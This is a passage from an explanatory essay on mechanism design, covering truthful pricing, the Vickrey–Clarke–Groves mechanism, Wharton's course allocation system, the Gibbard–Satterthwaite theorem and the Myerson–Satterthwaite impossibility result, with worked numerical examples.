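Azevedo and Budish also describe how to repair many of the mechanisms that fail, using a variant of the revelation principle. A mediator estimates the distribution of valuations from participants' reports and plays the equilibrium strategy for that distribution, so it doesn't need to know beforehand what participants believe about one another. As the market grows, each person's effect on the estimate vanishes and the estimate becomes accurate. The method works if the equilibrium outcome varies continuously with people's beliefs.

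### Course places at Wharton

Universities usually don't let students buy course places with money, so economists have had to find other ways to allocate them. Strategyproof methods perform poorly. Several researchers concluded that the best of them might be random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in random order and the first can take a whole timetable of popular courses before anyone else chooses.

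Budish designed an alternative called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Students report which courses and combinations they prefer, and all get nearly equal budgets of tokens that are worthless outside the system. A computer then searches for course prices at which each course gets roughly the right number of students when everyone receives the best timetable they can afford.

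The budgets can't be exactly equal, because then there might be no suitable prices. If two students with 100 tokens each want the last place on a course, both can afford it at any price up to 100 and neither can above that. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that student can afford the place at a price of 101. The prices are also only approximately right, since courses come in whole places and students want particular combinations of courses.

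A student who can't affect the prices has no reason to lie, because a false report can only make the computer buy her a timetable she likes less. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, adopted the system in 2013 in place of one that students could manipulate in a market of any size. Wharton tells students in the training manual: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)."

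In a 2016 version of their paper, Azevedo and Budish report that better incentives played a key role in the school's decision. Administrators had worried that the old system was easy to manipulate, but they did not worry that the new one fell short of exact strategyproofness. They also valued the truthful information the new system gave them about what students wanted. Azevedo and Budish cite student surveys as further evidence of its success, although Budish designed the system and so is not a neutral judge.

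### When one report still changes the price

Even in a very large market, one person can sometimes move the price a long way. Suppose a uniform-price auction has 1,000 bidders and 2,000 units, and the price is the highest at which bidders ask for at least 2,000 units, or zero if no such price exists. If everyone asks for two units at 100 dollars each, the price is 100 dollars. But if one bidder asks for only one unit, total demand is 1,999 and the price drops to zero. She gets one unit free, and the seller's revenue falls from 200,000 dollars to zero.

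Azevedo and Budish give a version of this example. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because the bidder knows exactly what everyone else will report, whereas the definition considers only full-support distributions. They argue that such knowledge is unrealistic, and that much less uncertainty than full support is often enough to stop misreporting from paying. If the other bidders are equally likely to want four units at 100 dollars or four at 25, the price in a large market is about equally likely to be 100 or 25, and one bidder has almost no chance of changing which. But some kinds of uncertainty don't help. If the others want two units each at either 100 or 200 dollars, the bidder can still bring the price down to zero, since she knows that all of them will pay at least 100.

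Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that the guarantee is weak for the market as a whole. It limits how much each person can expect to gain from lying, but it doesn't ensure that honesty is exactly the best policy for even a small fraction of participants in any actual market. A lie that earns one person very little can have a large effect on everyone else, as the seller's loss of 200,000 dollars illustrates, so a bound on individual gains does little to limit the damage that a few misreports could do.

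Uniform strategyproofness is a stronger proposed requirement. As the market grows, the probability that honesty is a dominant strategy for all participants at once must approach 1. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other participants report.

Their mechanism achieves this by rounding the distribution of reports to a nearby point on a randomly placed grid and calculating token prices from that point alone. Suppose, for simplicity, that prices depend only on the share of 1,000 students who want to study economics, and that the grid points are five percentage points apart. One student can change the share by 0.1 percentage points, which affects prices only if the share crosses the boundary between two grid points. Since the grid is placed at random, there is only a 4 percent chance that a boundary lies within 0.1 points of the actual share. Otherwise,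 no single student can change the prices.

A coarser grid would discourage misreporting more, but the prices would fit the students' actual preferences less well. Nguyen and colleagues show that the right grid size makes the mechanism both uniformly strategyproof and nearly efficient in large markets. In small markets, the mechanism loses some efficiency.

Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, describe a mechanism in which honesty is nearly optimal given the reports others actually make, not just on average over the reports they might make. This guarantee holds as long as the overall mix of preferences is close to one the designer specified in advance. A university might be able to specify that mix from years of enrolment records, but the guarantee doesn't apply if students' tastes have changed too much.

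### Laboratory markets with a few traders

In practice, markets can reach roughly the competitive price with far fewer traders than these theorems might suggest. In classic experiments published in 1962, Vernon Smith gave each student a private card showing the most they could pay for a unit, if they were a buyer, or the least they could accept, if they were a seller. Students called out bids and offers, which anyone could accept at any time. Nobody knew the numbers on the other cards, so nobody could work out the competitive price. Yet when Smith repeated the trading with the same cards, prices usually settled near it within a few rounds, with only a classroom of traders.

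In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of this success depended on the traders' intelligence. They replaced people with computer programs that made random bids and offers, in markets with a dozen traders. When the programs could trade at a loss, the markets lost much of the possible gains from trade. When Gode and Sunder barred buyers from bidding above their valuations and sellers from asking less than their costs, the markets achieved close to 100 percent of the gains. A buyer with a high valuation can make higher random bids than one with a low valuation, so is more likely to trade.

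Supply and demand stayed the same from round to round in both experiments, which favoured the market. Prices may settle less reliably when conditions keep changing.

None of these traders stated a valuation. The programs' bids were random, and Smith's students had an incentive to bid low and bargain upwards. An organiser who needs to know what each person would have paid has to give them a reason to answer honestly.

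## How can a price be set so that honesty is the best choice?

In a pay-as-bid sale, Alice bids low because her bid affects the price she pays. An organiser can remove this incentive by basing her price on something other than her bid, such as what the others bid, and giving her whatever she would choose at that price.

### Choosing from a menu

If everyone else's reports are fixed, each report a person could make leads to some outcome at some price. The person's menu is the full list of these pairs. The menu may depend on what the others report, but it can't depend on what the person reports, because it already covers every report the person could make.

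According to the menu principle, a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always brings each person their favourite item on their menu, meaning the one with the largest v_i(x) − p_i. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, credit the principle to Peter Hammond's *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979) and prove it for mechanisms without money. The proof works the same way with prices:

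- Suppose the mechanism is strategyproof. Everything on the menu is the result of some report the person could make. An honest report does at least as well as any of these, so it brings something at least as good as anything on the menu.
- Suppose instead that honest people always get their favourite item. A false report can only lead to another item on the same menu, so it can't bring them anything better.

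So each outcome on a menu can have only one price. If Alice could get the painting for 30 dollars with one report and for 40 dollars with another, she would lie whenever her honest report led to the higher price.

A posted price is the simplest example. The print shop's menu is one print for 30 dollars, two for 60, and so on, or no prints for no payment. The menu stays the same whatever a customer says the prints are worth.

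It is hard to know what price to post. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), imagined a public agency that handled all trade in a commodity. If the agency knew the competitive price, it could set that price, and buyers and sellers would take it as given. But the agency would have to get much of the information it needed from those same buyers and sellers, who could understate their demand or supply, or hold back trades, to try to move the price in their favour.

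A menu doesn't need prices. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a simple way to work out a doctor's menu under deferred acceptance, the procedure for matching doctors with hospitals. They leave the doctor out and run the procedure with the hospitals making the offers. The doctor's menu is then every hospital that still has a free place or ranks the doctor above someone it has just matched with. The doctor gets the hospital they ranked highest on this menu. The usual description, with its rounds of applications and rejections, gives the same result but makes it much harder to see why honesty is safe.

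### The second-price auction

For a single item, Vickrey proposed selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Suppose the painting is worth 80 dollars to Alice, and let b be the highest bid from anyone else. Her menu is the painting for b dollars or nothing for nothing. There are three cases:

- If b is below 80, an honest bid wins and gains her 80 − b dollars. Any other bid above b wins at the same price, and a bid below b loses her the gain.
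- If b is above 80, an honest bid loses and costs her nothing. Any other bid below b also loses, and a bid above b wins the painting for more than it is worth to her.
- If b is exactly 80, she gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

Bidding 80 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever b turns out to be. Alice doesn't need to know or guess the others' bids. Vickrey saw this as an important advantage, because bidders in a pay-as-bid sale have to study the whole market as well as the item. Some will misjudge the market, and the item may then go to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

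Honesty is no longer the best choice if the winner pays the third-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the painting at 80 dollars and the other bids are 90 and 50. If she bids 80, she loses, but if she bids 91, she wins and pays only 50. Her menu includes the painting for 50 dollars, but an honest bid doesn't get it for her. Vickrey concluded that bidders would bid more than their valuations under this rule and would again have to guess what the others were doing.

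The seller in a second-price auction gives up the difference between the two highest bids, but people bid more when they don't have to pay what they bid. If Alice's and Bob's valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the higher one averages 66.67 dollars and the lower one 33.33. The winner bids half the higher valuation in the pay-as-bid sale and pays the lower valuation in the second-price auction, so both bring in 33.33 dollars on average. Vickrey proved that the two averages are also equal with more bidders, if all their valuations come from the same range in this way. When some bidders tend to have higher valuations than others, either format may bring in more.

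Bidders also have to trust the seller, who could invent a bid just below the highest one. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party should collect the bids and that the winner should see the second-highest bid.

### Charging people for the loss they cause

If Alice wins the painting at Bob's bid, she pays exactly what it would have been worth to him. Her payment equals the loss that her presence causes the other bidders. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 applied the same idea to public decisions, and economists now call the general version the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG mechanism. It has four steps:

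1. Everyone reports a valuation v_j(x) for each possible outcome x.
2. The organiser chooses the outcome x* with the highest total reported value.
3. For each person i, the organiser works out the highest total value the others could have had if i's valuation didn't count.
4. Person i pays the difference between that figure and the total value the others get from x*.

As a formula, with sums over everybody except i, the payment is

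p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*).

To see why honesty is best, subtract this payment from i's true valuation of the outcome. Person i's gain is

[v_i(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*)] − max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x).

The last term doesn't depend on i's report. The part in brackets is the total value of the outcome, based on i's true valuation and the others' reported ones. If i is honest, the organiser chooses the outcome that maximises this total. If i lies, the organiser maximises a different total and may choose an outcome that is worse for i, but never a better one. This holds whether or not the others are honest.

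Suppose three neighbours must choose between policy A and policy B. Compared with B, policy A is worth 5 dollars to Clara and 2 dollars to David, and it costs Emma 4 dollars. The total is +3 dollars, so the mechanism chooses A. Without Clara, the total would be −2 dollars and the mechanism would choose B, so she pays 2 dollars. David and Emma pay nothing, because A would still win if either one were absent.

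Without payments, Emma could get B by claiming that A would cost her 8 dollars, which would bring the total down to −1. Under the VCG mechanism, this claim also leads to B, but Emma has to pay the 7 dollars that Clara and David lose as a result, which is more than the 4 dollars she would lose under A.

The three menus are:

| Person | Value of A compared with B | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|---|
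| Clara | +$5 | $2 | $0 |
| David | +$2 | $0 | $1 |
| Emma | −$4 | $0 | $7 |

All three prefer A at these prices, including Emma, who would like B if it were free. Nobody's report affects their own prices, unlike with Lindahl's personal prices for a street lamp. The mechanism can't simply return Clara's 2 dollars to the three neighbours, because a refund that depended on their own reports could give them a new reason to lie.

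The same payments remove the reason to hide demand when two identical units are sold. For example, buyer A values a first unit at 10 dollars and a second at 8, and buyer B values a single unit at 6. If both are honest, A wins both units. B would have won a unit worth 6 dollars if A were absent, so A pays 6 dollars in total and gains 18 − 6 = 12 dollars. If A hides the second valuation, each buyer gets one unit. A then pays nothing, because B loses nothing from A's presence, and gains 10 dollars. Honesty is now better for A by 2 dollars, whereas hiding was better by 4 dollars under the uniform price.

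Buyer A can get one unit for free or two for 6 dollars. The 6 dollars is what the second unit would have been worth to buyer B.

Vickrey worked out payments of this kind for markets with many units. He disliked that large buyers pay a lower average price than small ones and large suppliers receive a higher one, which would give firms a reason to merge.

### Which outcome rules can payments make truthful?

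The VCG mechanism always chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, but an organiser might have another goal, such as raising more revenue or helping a particular group. In that case, whether payments can make people honest depends on the rule used to choose the outcome.

The price is easiest to set when each person either wins or loses and a single number describes what winning is worth to them. If losers pay nothing, each person faces a single price for winning, c, and an honest person wins if their valuation is above c. So a higher report can never turn a win into a loss. Economists call an outcome rule with this property monotone. The winner must pay c, the lowest report that would still have won, which is known as the critical price. Conversely, any monotone rule becomes truthful if winners pay their critical price.

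For example, a seller who wants to help a museum could count the museum's bid double. If Alice bids 80 dollars and the museum bids 60, the museum wins, because its bid counts as 120. It would have won with any bid above 40, so it pays 40. If the museum had bid 30, Alice would have won and paid 60. Both do best by bidding honestly, although the painting sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

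By contrast, no payments can make bidders honest if the painting goes to the second-highest bidder. If the rival bids are $90 and $50, Alice wins by reporting $80 and loses by reporting $95. But if the price on the menu is acceptable to her when she values the painting at $80, she would also want to buy it at that price when she values it at $95, so she would lie and report $80.

Roger Myerson extended this analysis in 1981 to cases where winning is a matter of chance, including chance that comes from not knowing the others' valuations. Let w(v) be a person's probability of winning with report v, and p(v) their average payment. Honesty is best on average exactly when w never falls as v rises and

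p(v) = v · w(v) − ∫₀ᵛ w(t) dt,

assuming that someone who places no value on winning pays nothing. If Alice faces Bob and the higher valuation wins, then w(v) = v/100 and the formula gives p(v) = v²/200. With a valuation of 80, she pays 32 dollars on average, or 40 each time she wins. That holds whether she bids half her valuation and pays her bid, reports honestly and pays half her report, or pays Bob's bid in a second-price auction. The outcome rule fixes her average payment, which is why all three sales bring the seller the same revenue.

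Myerson used this result to find the auction that raises the most money on average. For Alice and Bob, it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50 dollars. The minimum raises the seller's average revenue from 33.33 to 41.67 dollars, and honesty is still the best choice. But a quarter of the time, both bidders value the painting at less than 50 dollars and it goes unsold.

Things are harder when one number can't describe a person's valuation. Suppose a manager gives each worker a week's holiday in June, July or August, and always assigns the worker's second choice. A worker may have any of three valuations, in hundreds of dollars:

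| Type of worker | June | July | August | Week assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes July best | 2 | 3 | 0 | June |
| Likes August best | 0 | 2 | 3 | July |
| Likes June best | 3 | 0 | 2 | August |

The manager has to charge at least 100 dollars more for July than for June to stop the worker who likes July best from lying to get it. Similarly, August has to cost at least 100 dollars more than July, and June at least 100 dollars more than August. No set of prices can meet all three conditions. If only two of these types of worker existed, some prices would work, so comparing valuations two at a time doesn't reveal the problem.

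Jean-Charles Rochet gave the general condition, cyclic monotonicity, in 1987. Hold the others' reports fixed, take any list of valuations v₁, …, v_k that a person might have, and let x₁, …, x_k be the outcomes the rule assigns to them. The condition is that

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_k(x_k) ≥ v₁(x₂) + v₂(x₃) + … + v_k(x₁).

In other words, if the valuations belonged to k different people, passing the outcomes around the circle couldn't raise their total value. In the holiday example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9, so the rule fails.

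The condition is necessary because each type must prefer its own outcome, at its price, to the next one in the circle. Each preference is an inequality, and when we add up all k of them, the prices cancel and leave the condition above. The condition is also sufficient. Each inequality sets a minimum difference between two prices, and suitable prices exist as long as these minimum differences don't add up to more than zero around any circle, which the condition guarantees.

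Cyclic monotonicity permits few rules when people's valuations could be anything. In 1979, Kevin Roberts proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and valuations are unrestricted, payments can make only one family of rules truthful. These rules give each person's valuation a fixed weight, may add a fixed bonus to some outcomes, and choose the outcome with the highest total. So a council that always wanted the best policy for its worst-off resident couldn't use payments to get honest answers from everyone. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky's *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* extends Roberts's theorem to some cases where the organiser can rule out certain valuations.

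### Are any other payments both efficient and truthful?

An organiser can change the VCG payments without affecting anyone's incentives. Person i's payment can take the form

p_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*),

where h_i is any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Changing h_i raises or lowers every price on i's menu by the same amount, so i's favourite item stays the same. Economists call these Groves mechanisms. The VCG mechanism is the one in which h_i is the best total the others could have had without i.

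Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that no other payments make an efficient outcome rule strategyproof if people may have any valuations, or any continuous ones. Organisers often know more than that about valuations. For instance, they may know that each extra unit is worth less to a buyer than the one before. The proof leaves open whether such knowledge would allow better payments.

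Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that even when the set of possible valuations is restricted, Groves schemes are usually still the only efficient mechanisms that make honesty the best choice whatever others report. His theorem applies whenever that set is smoothly connected, meaning that any possible valuation can change gradually into any other through valuations that are also possible. The change must be differentiable, and its rate must stay bounded for the outcomes the mechanism might choose along the way. Every convex set of valuations, which is one that contains all weighted averages of any two of its members, meets this condition.

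The proof starts by supposing that a person's payment also includes an extra amount that varies with their own report. Under a Groves mechanism without this extra amount, an honest report maximises the person's gain, and a slight lie reduces it very little because small changes near a maximum make almost no difference. If the extra amount changed steadily with the report, a slight lie in the right direction would therefore leave the person better off. So the extra amount can't change along a smooth path of valuations. If such paths link all the possible valuations, it must be the same for every report.

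The theorem can fail when there are gaps between the possible valuations. Suppose the seller knows that the painting is worth either 20 or 80 dollars to Alice, and Bob has bid 50. Efficiency requires selling to Alice only if her valuation is 80. The VCG price is 50, but Alice would make the same choice at any price between 20 and 80, so the seller could charge her 79. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) works out which payments raise the most money when valuations have these gaps.

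Holmström considered his result negative. Groves mechanisms have undesirable properties, such as payments that needn't add up to zero, and he had shown that an organiser usually can't avoid these mechanisms by ruling out some valuations.

### When ordinary market prices are already truthful

The uniqueness theorems show that efficient prices make honesty the best choice for every possible valuation only if they equal the VCG payments, apart from amounts that a person's own report can't affect. This result shows when it is wrong to criticize market-clearing prices for giving traders no incentive to reveal the information needed to set them, a long-standing criticism that Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022) describe.

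In the sale of three concert tickets to people who value them at $90, $70, $50, $35 and $10, any price between $35 and $50 balances supply and demand. Each winner takes a ticket that would otherwise go to the person who values it at $35, so the VCG payment is $35, the lowest competitive price. If the organiser charged the highest competitive price of $50 instead, the person who values a ticket at $50 could claim to value it at $36, which would lower the price to $36 and save them $14.

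*Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) shows that prices can also make honesty the best choice when the items differ, as long as each buyer wants at most one. In this setting, which economists call an assignment market, the lowest competitive prices equal the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments. If an organiser asks buyers for their valuations and charges these prices, no buyer can gain by lying.

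The lecture notes *MTNS 2022 Ch10* (2022) give an example with one unit each of two items and three buyers:

| | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Item B | 60 | 20 | 10 |

The best assignment gives item B to buyer 1 and item A to buyer 3, for a total value of 100. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would get item B, which they value at 20, so buyer 1 pays 20. Without buyer 3, the best total for the other two would be 90 instead of their current 60, so buyer 3 pays 30.

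The lowest competitive prices are also 30 for item A and 20 for item B. If either price were lower, buyer 2 would want to buy that item too. At these prices, buyer 1 gains 40 from either item, buyer 3 gains 10 from item A but would lose by buying item B, and buyer 2 gains nothing from either. Each item has a single price for everyone, even though the VCG formula calculates each buyer's payment separately.

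The highest competitive prices are 40 for item A and 30 for item B. At those prices, buyer 1 could save 9 by claiming that item B was worth only 21 and item A was worth nothing.

But the highest prices are the ones that encourage sellers to be honest. The best total would fall from 100 to 60 without item A and to 70 without item B, so item A contributes 40 and item B contributes 30. A seller who received less than their item contributes could gain by overstating their costs. In this market, no single set of prices gives both buyers and sellers everything they contribute.

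The gap between the two sets of prices narrows when everyone has close substitutes. In the coffee market, where sellers bring 4 kilos per buyer and the competitive price is 6 dollars, each buyer pays 24 dollars. The VCG payment is what the other buyers would have gained from those 4 kilos:

| Number of buyers | Payment at the competitive price | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24 | $16.00 |
| 10 | $24 | $23.11 |
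| 100 | $24 | $23.92 |

With two buyers, the other buyer would drink all of the extra coffee and value each additional kilo less. If there were a hundred buyers, each of the others would get so little extra coffee that a kilo would still be worth almost 6 dollars to them.

Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, define perfect competition as the case where this gap disappears. In that case, nobody can change the competitive prices by changing what they buy or sell, and everyone gains their marginal product, the amount by which their presence raises the total gains from trade. The VCG mechanism also gives buyers their marginal product. Buyer 1 in the assignment market gains 60 − 20 = 40, and without that buyer the total would fall by the same amount, from 100 to 60. Makowski and Ostroy had shown in 1987 that perfect competition is the only VCG-type mechanism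 in which payments balance and everyone takes part voluntarily.

Even if traders behave as if they couldn't affect prices, they may have a reason to do otherwise. Makowski and Ostroy give the example of a firm that is the only possible producer of a valuable good and can make any amount at the same cost per unit. If it takes the price as given, the outcome is efficient, but the firm earns no profit, which is far less than it contributes to society. It could do better by restricting its output.

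Makowski and Ostroy use this distinction to criticise both sides of the debate over central planning. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had proposed that socialist planners announce prices and instruct factory managers to treat them as given. Hayek argued against planning on the grounds that planners lack local knowledge, but Lange and Lerner's plan also used prices to convey that knowledge, so Makowski and Ostroy think his objection largely doesn't apply to it. A better objection is that the managers would have no reason to follow the instruction or report honestly, since their reward wouldn't match what they contributed.

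A single price for everyone also makes it harder for people to gain by lying together. Suppose two of the ten coffee buyers are friends. Under the VCG mechanism, each would pay 23.11 dollars for 4 kilos, or 46.22 dollars together. If one pretends to want twice as much and the other to want none, the first gets 8 kilos for 44 dollars. They can then share the coffee in secret and save 2.22 dollars.

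*Markets as Constraints* (Hammond, 1987) studies this kind of lying combined with hidden trade in an economy with a continuum of people. No finite group can gain from it if everyone faces the same price per unit for resalable goods, and if people whom the organiser can't tell apart can choose from the same set of purchases. Under some further assumptions, these conditions are also necessary, so an organiser who can't prevent secret resale has to use ordinary market prices.

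## What can no truthful mechanism achieve?

Payments can make honesty the best choice, and without them honesty is much harder to secure. But many groups have to decide without payments. A town, for example, doesn't charge voters for getting the result they want.

### Voting without payments

Suppose nine residents vote on what to do with an empty plot. Four want a park, four want a library, and Clara wants a swimming pool, with the library as her second choice. The option with the most votes wins, and the park wins ties. If Clara votes for the pool, the park wins. If she votes for the library, it wins by five votes to four, so she does better by hiding her first choice.

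A different voting rule might remove Clara's reason to lie, but it would give somebody else a reason in some other case. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. As Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance, has at least one of three defects:

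- Somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.
- One person, the dictator, always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- No more than two outcomes are possible.

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two voters, Alice and Bob, and three options, each of which can win. If the rule is strategyproof, Bob's ranking fixes a menu of options for Alice, and she gets the one on it that she ranks highest.

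1. An option wins if both voters rank it first. To see why, start with any two rankings that make it win. If Alice moves it to the top of hers, it is still on her menu, so she still gets it. The same then goes for Bob. Bob's favourite is therefore always on Alice's menu, because she can get it by ranking it first too.
2. Alice's menu can't contain exactly two options. Suppose Bob likes the park best and the pool second, and Alice's menu is the park and the library. If she ranks the pool first and the library second, she gets the library. But Bob could then get the pool, which he prefers, by claiming that it is his favourite. A slightly longer argument covers the case where Bob likes the library second.
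3. The menu is therefore either Bob's favourite alone or all three options. If it depended on Bob's ranking which of these Alice faced, he would sometimes gain by sending a false ranking that restricts her. So one kind of menu must apply throughout, which makes either Bob or Alice the dictator.

Dropping an assumption can make honest voting possible. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting against your favourite can only help the other option. If the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof too.

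### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Gibbard's 1977 paper asked whether chance would help. Voters then have to compare lotteries, so he called a scheme strategyproof only if no lie can raise a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities fit the voter's true ranking. He gave three examples:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the option at the top of it.
- Draw two options at random and use the ballots to hold a majority vote between them.
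- Toss a coin to decide which of these methods to use.

Honesty is best under all three. If your ballot is drawn, you want it to show your true favourite. If two options are drawn, ranking them falsely can only help the one you like less.

Gibbard called these schemes "unattractive", but proved that every strategyproof scheme is much like them. Each must be a lottery, with fixed odds, over rules that either depend on only one voter's ballot or restrict the outcome to two fixed options.

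In the proof, one voter swaps two neighbouring options, x and y, on their ballot. In a strategyproof scheme, the swap can move probability only from the option that moved down to the one that moved up. Otherwise a voter with suitable utilities could gain by lying. Gibbard showed that the amount moved is the sum of two parts. One depends only on that voter's ballot and corresponds to the one-voter rules. The other depends only on how each voter ranks x against y and corresponds to the two-option rules.

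A two-option rule will sometimes choose something that everyone likes less than a third option. An organiser who wants to prevent this can only draw a ballot at random, perhaps giving some voters a better chance than others. Even then, everyone may prefer a different option to the draw. Suppose Alice values the park at 1, the library at 0.9 and the pool at 0, while Bob values the pool at 1, the library at 0.9 and the park at 0. Drawing a ballot gives each of them 0.5 on average, so both would rather have the library for certain. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof scheme can always avoid such losses only if it has a single dictator.

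Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that a strategyproof scheme also cannot always elect an option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote. If the organiser draws two of ten options at random and holds a majority vote between them, such an option wins only 20 percent of the time, because it must first be drawn. Using less chance doesn't help. Barberà (1977) showed in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that a scheme that respects unanimous wishes and limits the role of chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

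Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters can't declare ties. If they can, a scheme could let a deputy choose among the dictator's joint favourites, which is strategyproof but isn't one of the lotteries Gibbard described. He thought this exception unimportant because a strategyproof scheme must still behave like one of his lotteries whenever nobody declares a tie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the ballot draw to voters with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

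### Who gets the money?

Payments offer a way around these results, but somebody has to receive the money. In an auction the seller keeps it, but a group making a joint decision may have no seller.

Suppose Alice and Bob have inherited the painting together, and it should go to whoever values it more. If Alice values it at 80 dollars and Bob at 60, the VCG mechanism gives it to Alice and charges her 60. Bob can't have the 60 dollars, because he would then have a reason to overstate his valuation. If the money goes to an outsider, Alice and Bob are left with only 20 dollars of the painting's 80-dollar value.

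Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that Groves payments generally can't avoid this problem. With two people, the payments add up to

h_A + h_B − W,

where W is the total value of the chosen outcome, h_A depends only on Bob's report and h_B only on Alice's. The payments therefore balance only if W is always the sum of one number that depends on Alice's report and another that depends on Bob's.

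For the painting, W is the higher of the two valuations. If Alice and Bob can each value it at either 20 or 80, there are four cases. If W were such a sum, its total over the two cases where they agree would equal its total over the two where they disagree, because each pair of cases includes each person's two possible valuations once. But the total is 20 + 80 = 100 when they agree and 80 + 80 = 160 when they disagree.

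In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the payments by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. A Groves mechanism in effect pays each person the value that the others get from the outcome, while theirs pays the value that the others would get on average, given that person's own report. Since Alice's reward depends only on her report, Bob can pay it without affecting his own incentives.

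Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. If Alice reports r, Bob gets the painting only if he values it at more than r, and this is worth 50 − r²/200 dollars to him on average. Bob pays Alice that amount. If he reports s, she pays him 50 − s²/200. The net result is that Alice pays Bob

(r² − s²)/200.

With valuations of 80 and 60, Alice gets the painting and pays Bob 14 dollars, and no money goes to outsiders.

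If Alice values the painting at v, a report of r brings her vr/100 − r²/200 on average, plus an amount she can't affect. This is largest when r = v, so honesty is her best choice. But as under the pay-half rule, she could gain by lying if she knew Bob's report. To calculate the payments, the organiser also needs to know how likely each valuation is.

### When the owner can refuse to sell

Another weakness of D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism is that some people who know their own valuation may expect to do worse under it than if no trade took place (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983, *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*).

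Joint owners like Alice and Bob are better off taking part in the mechanism. An owner who values the painting at v expects to gain v²/200 + 16.67 dollars from it, which is always more than the v/2 that a half share is worth to them. But if Alice owned the whole painting and valued it at 80 dollars, she would rather keep it, because she could expect only 48.67 dollars from the mechanism.

Bob could pay her a fixed fee to take part. If she valued the painting at 100 dollars, she would expect 66.67 dollars from the mechanism and would need a fee of at least 33.33 dollars. But if Bob placed no value on the painting, he would expect to gain only 16.67 dollars and would refuse to pay more than that. No fee is acceptable to both, because the least she would accept is 16.67 dollars more than the most he would pay.

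Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism can solve the problem. Their theorem concerns a seller with one object and a single buyer. Each knows their own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent. Both people are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility. Each valuation can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

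- Honesty is best on average.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the buyer values it less.
- Both people expect to do at least as well as without trade, whatever their valuation.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

Hurwicz's theorem had shown a similar conflict for strategyproof mechanisms, but here it remains even when honesty only has to be best on average.

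Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the VCG mechanism, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's. Each gains the full difference between the two valuations, so together they gain twice what the trade creates, and an outsider has to cover the shortfall. Efficient trade creates an average gain of 1/6, so the subsidy must also average 1/6, or 16.67 dollars if 1 stands for 100 dollars.

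Other payments can't reduce the subsidy. An efficient outcome rule determines how a person's average gain changes with their valuation, as in Myerson's formula for auctions, so the organiser can only raise or lower everyone's gain by a fixed amount. Any reduction would leave the keenest seller's opposite, one who values the object at 1, or a buyer who values it at 0, expecting a loss. For other distributions, the smallest possible subsidy is

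∫ F_S(t) · (1 − F_B(t)) dt

over the range where the valuations overlap. Here F_S(t) and F_B(t) are the probabilities that the seller's and buyer's valuations are below t.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the valuations of people who trade, on the scale from 0 to 1, must differ by at least 1/2 on average. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average difference would be only 1/3, so the mechanism has to block the least valuable trades. If it allows only trades where the valuations differ by at least g, the average difference is g + (1 − g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g = 1/4.

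The best mechanism therefore allows a trade only if the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gain when it does is 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about 84 percent of the possible 1/6.

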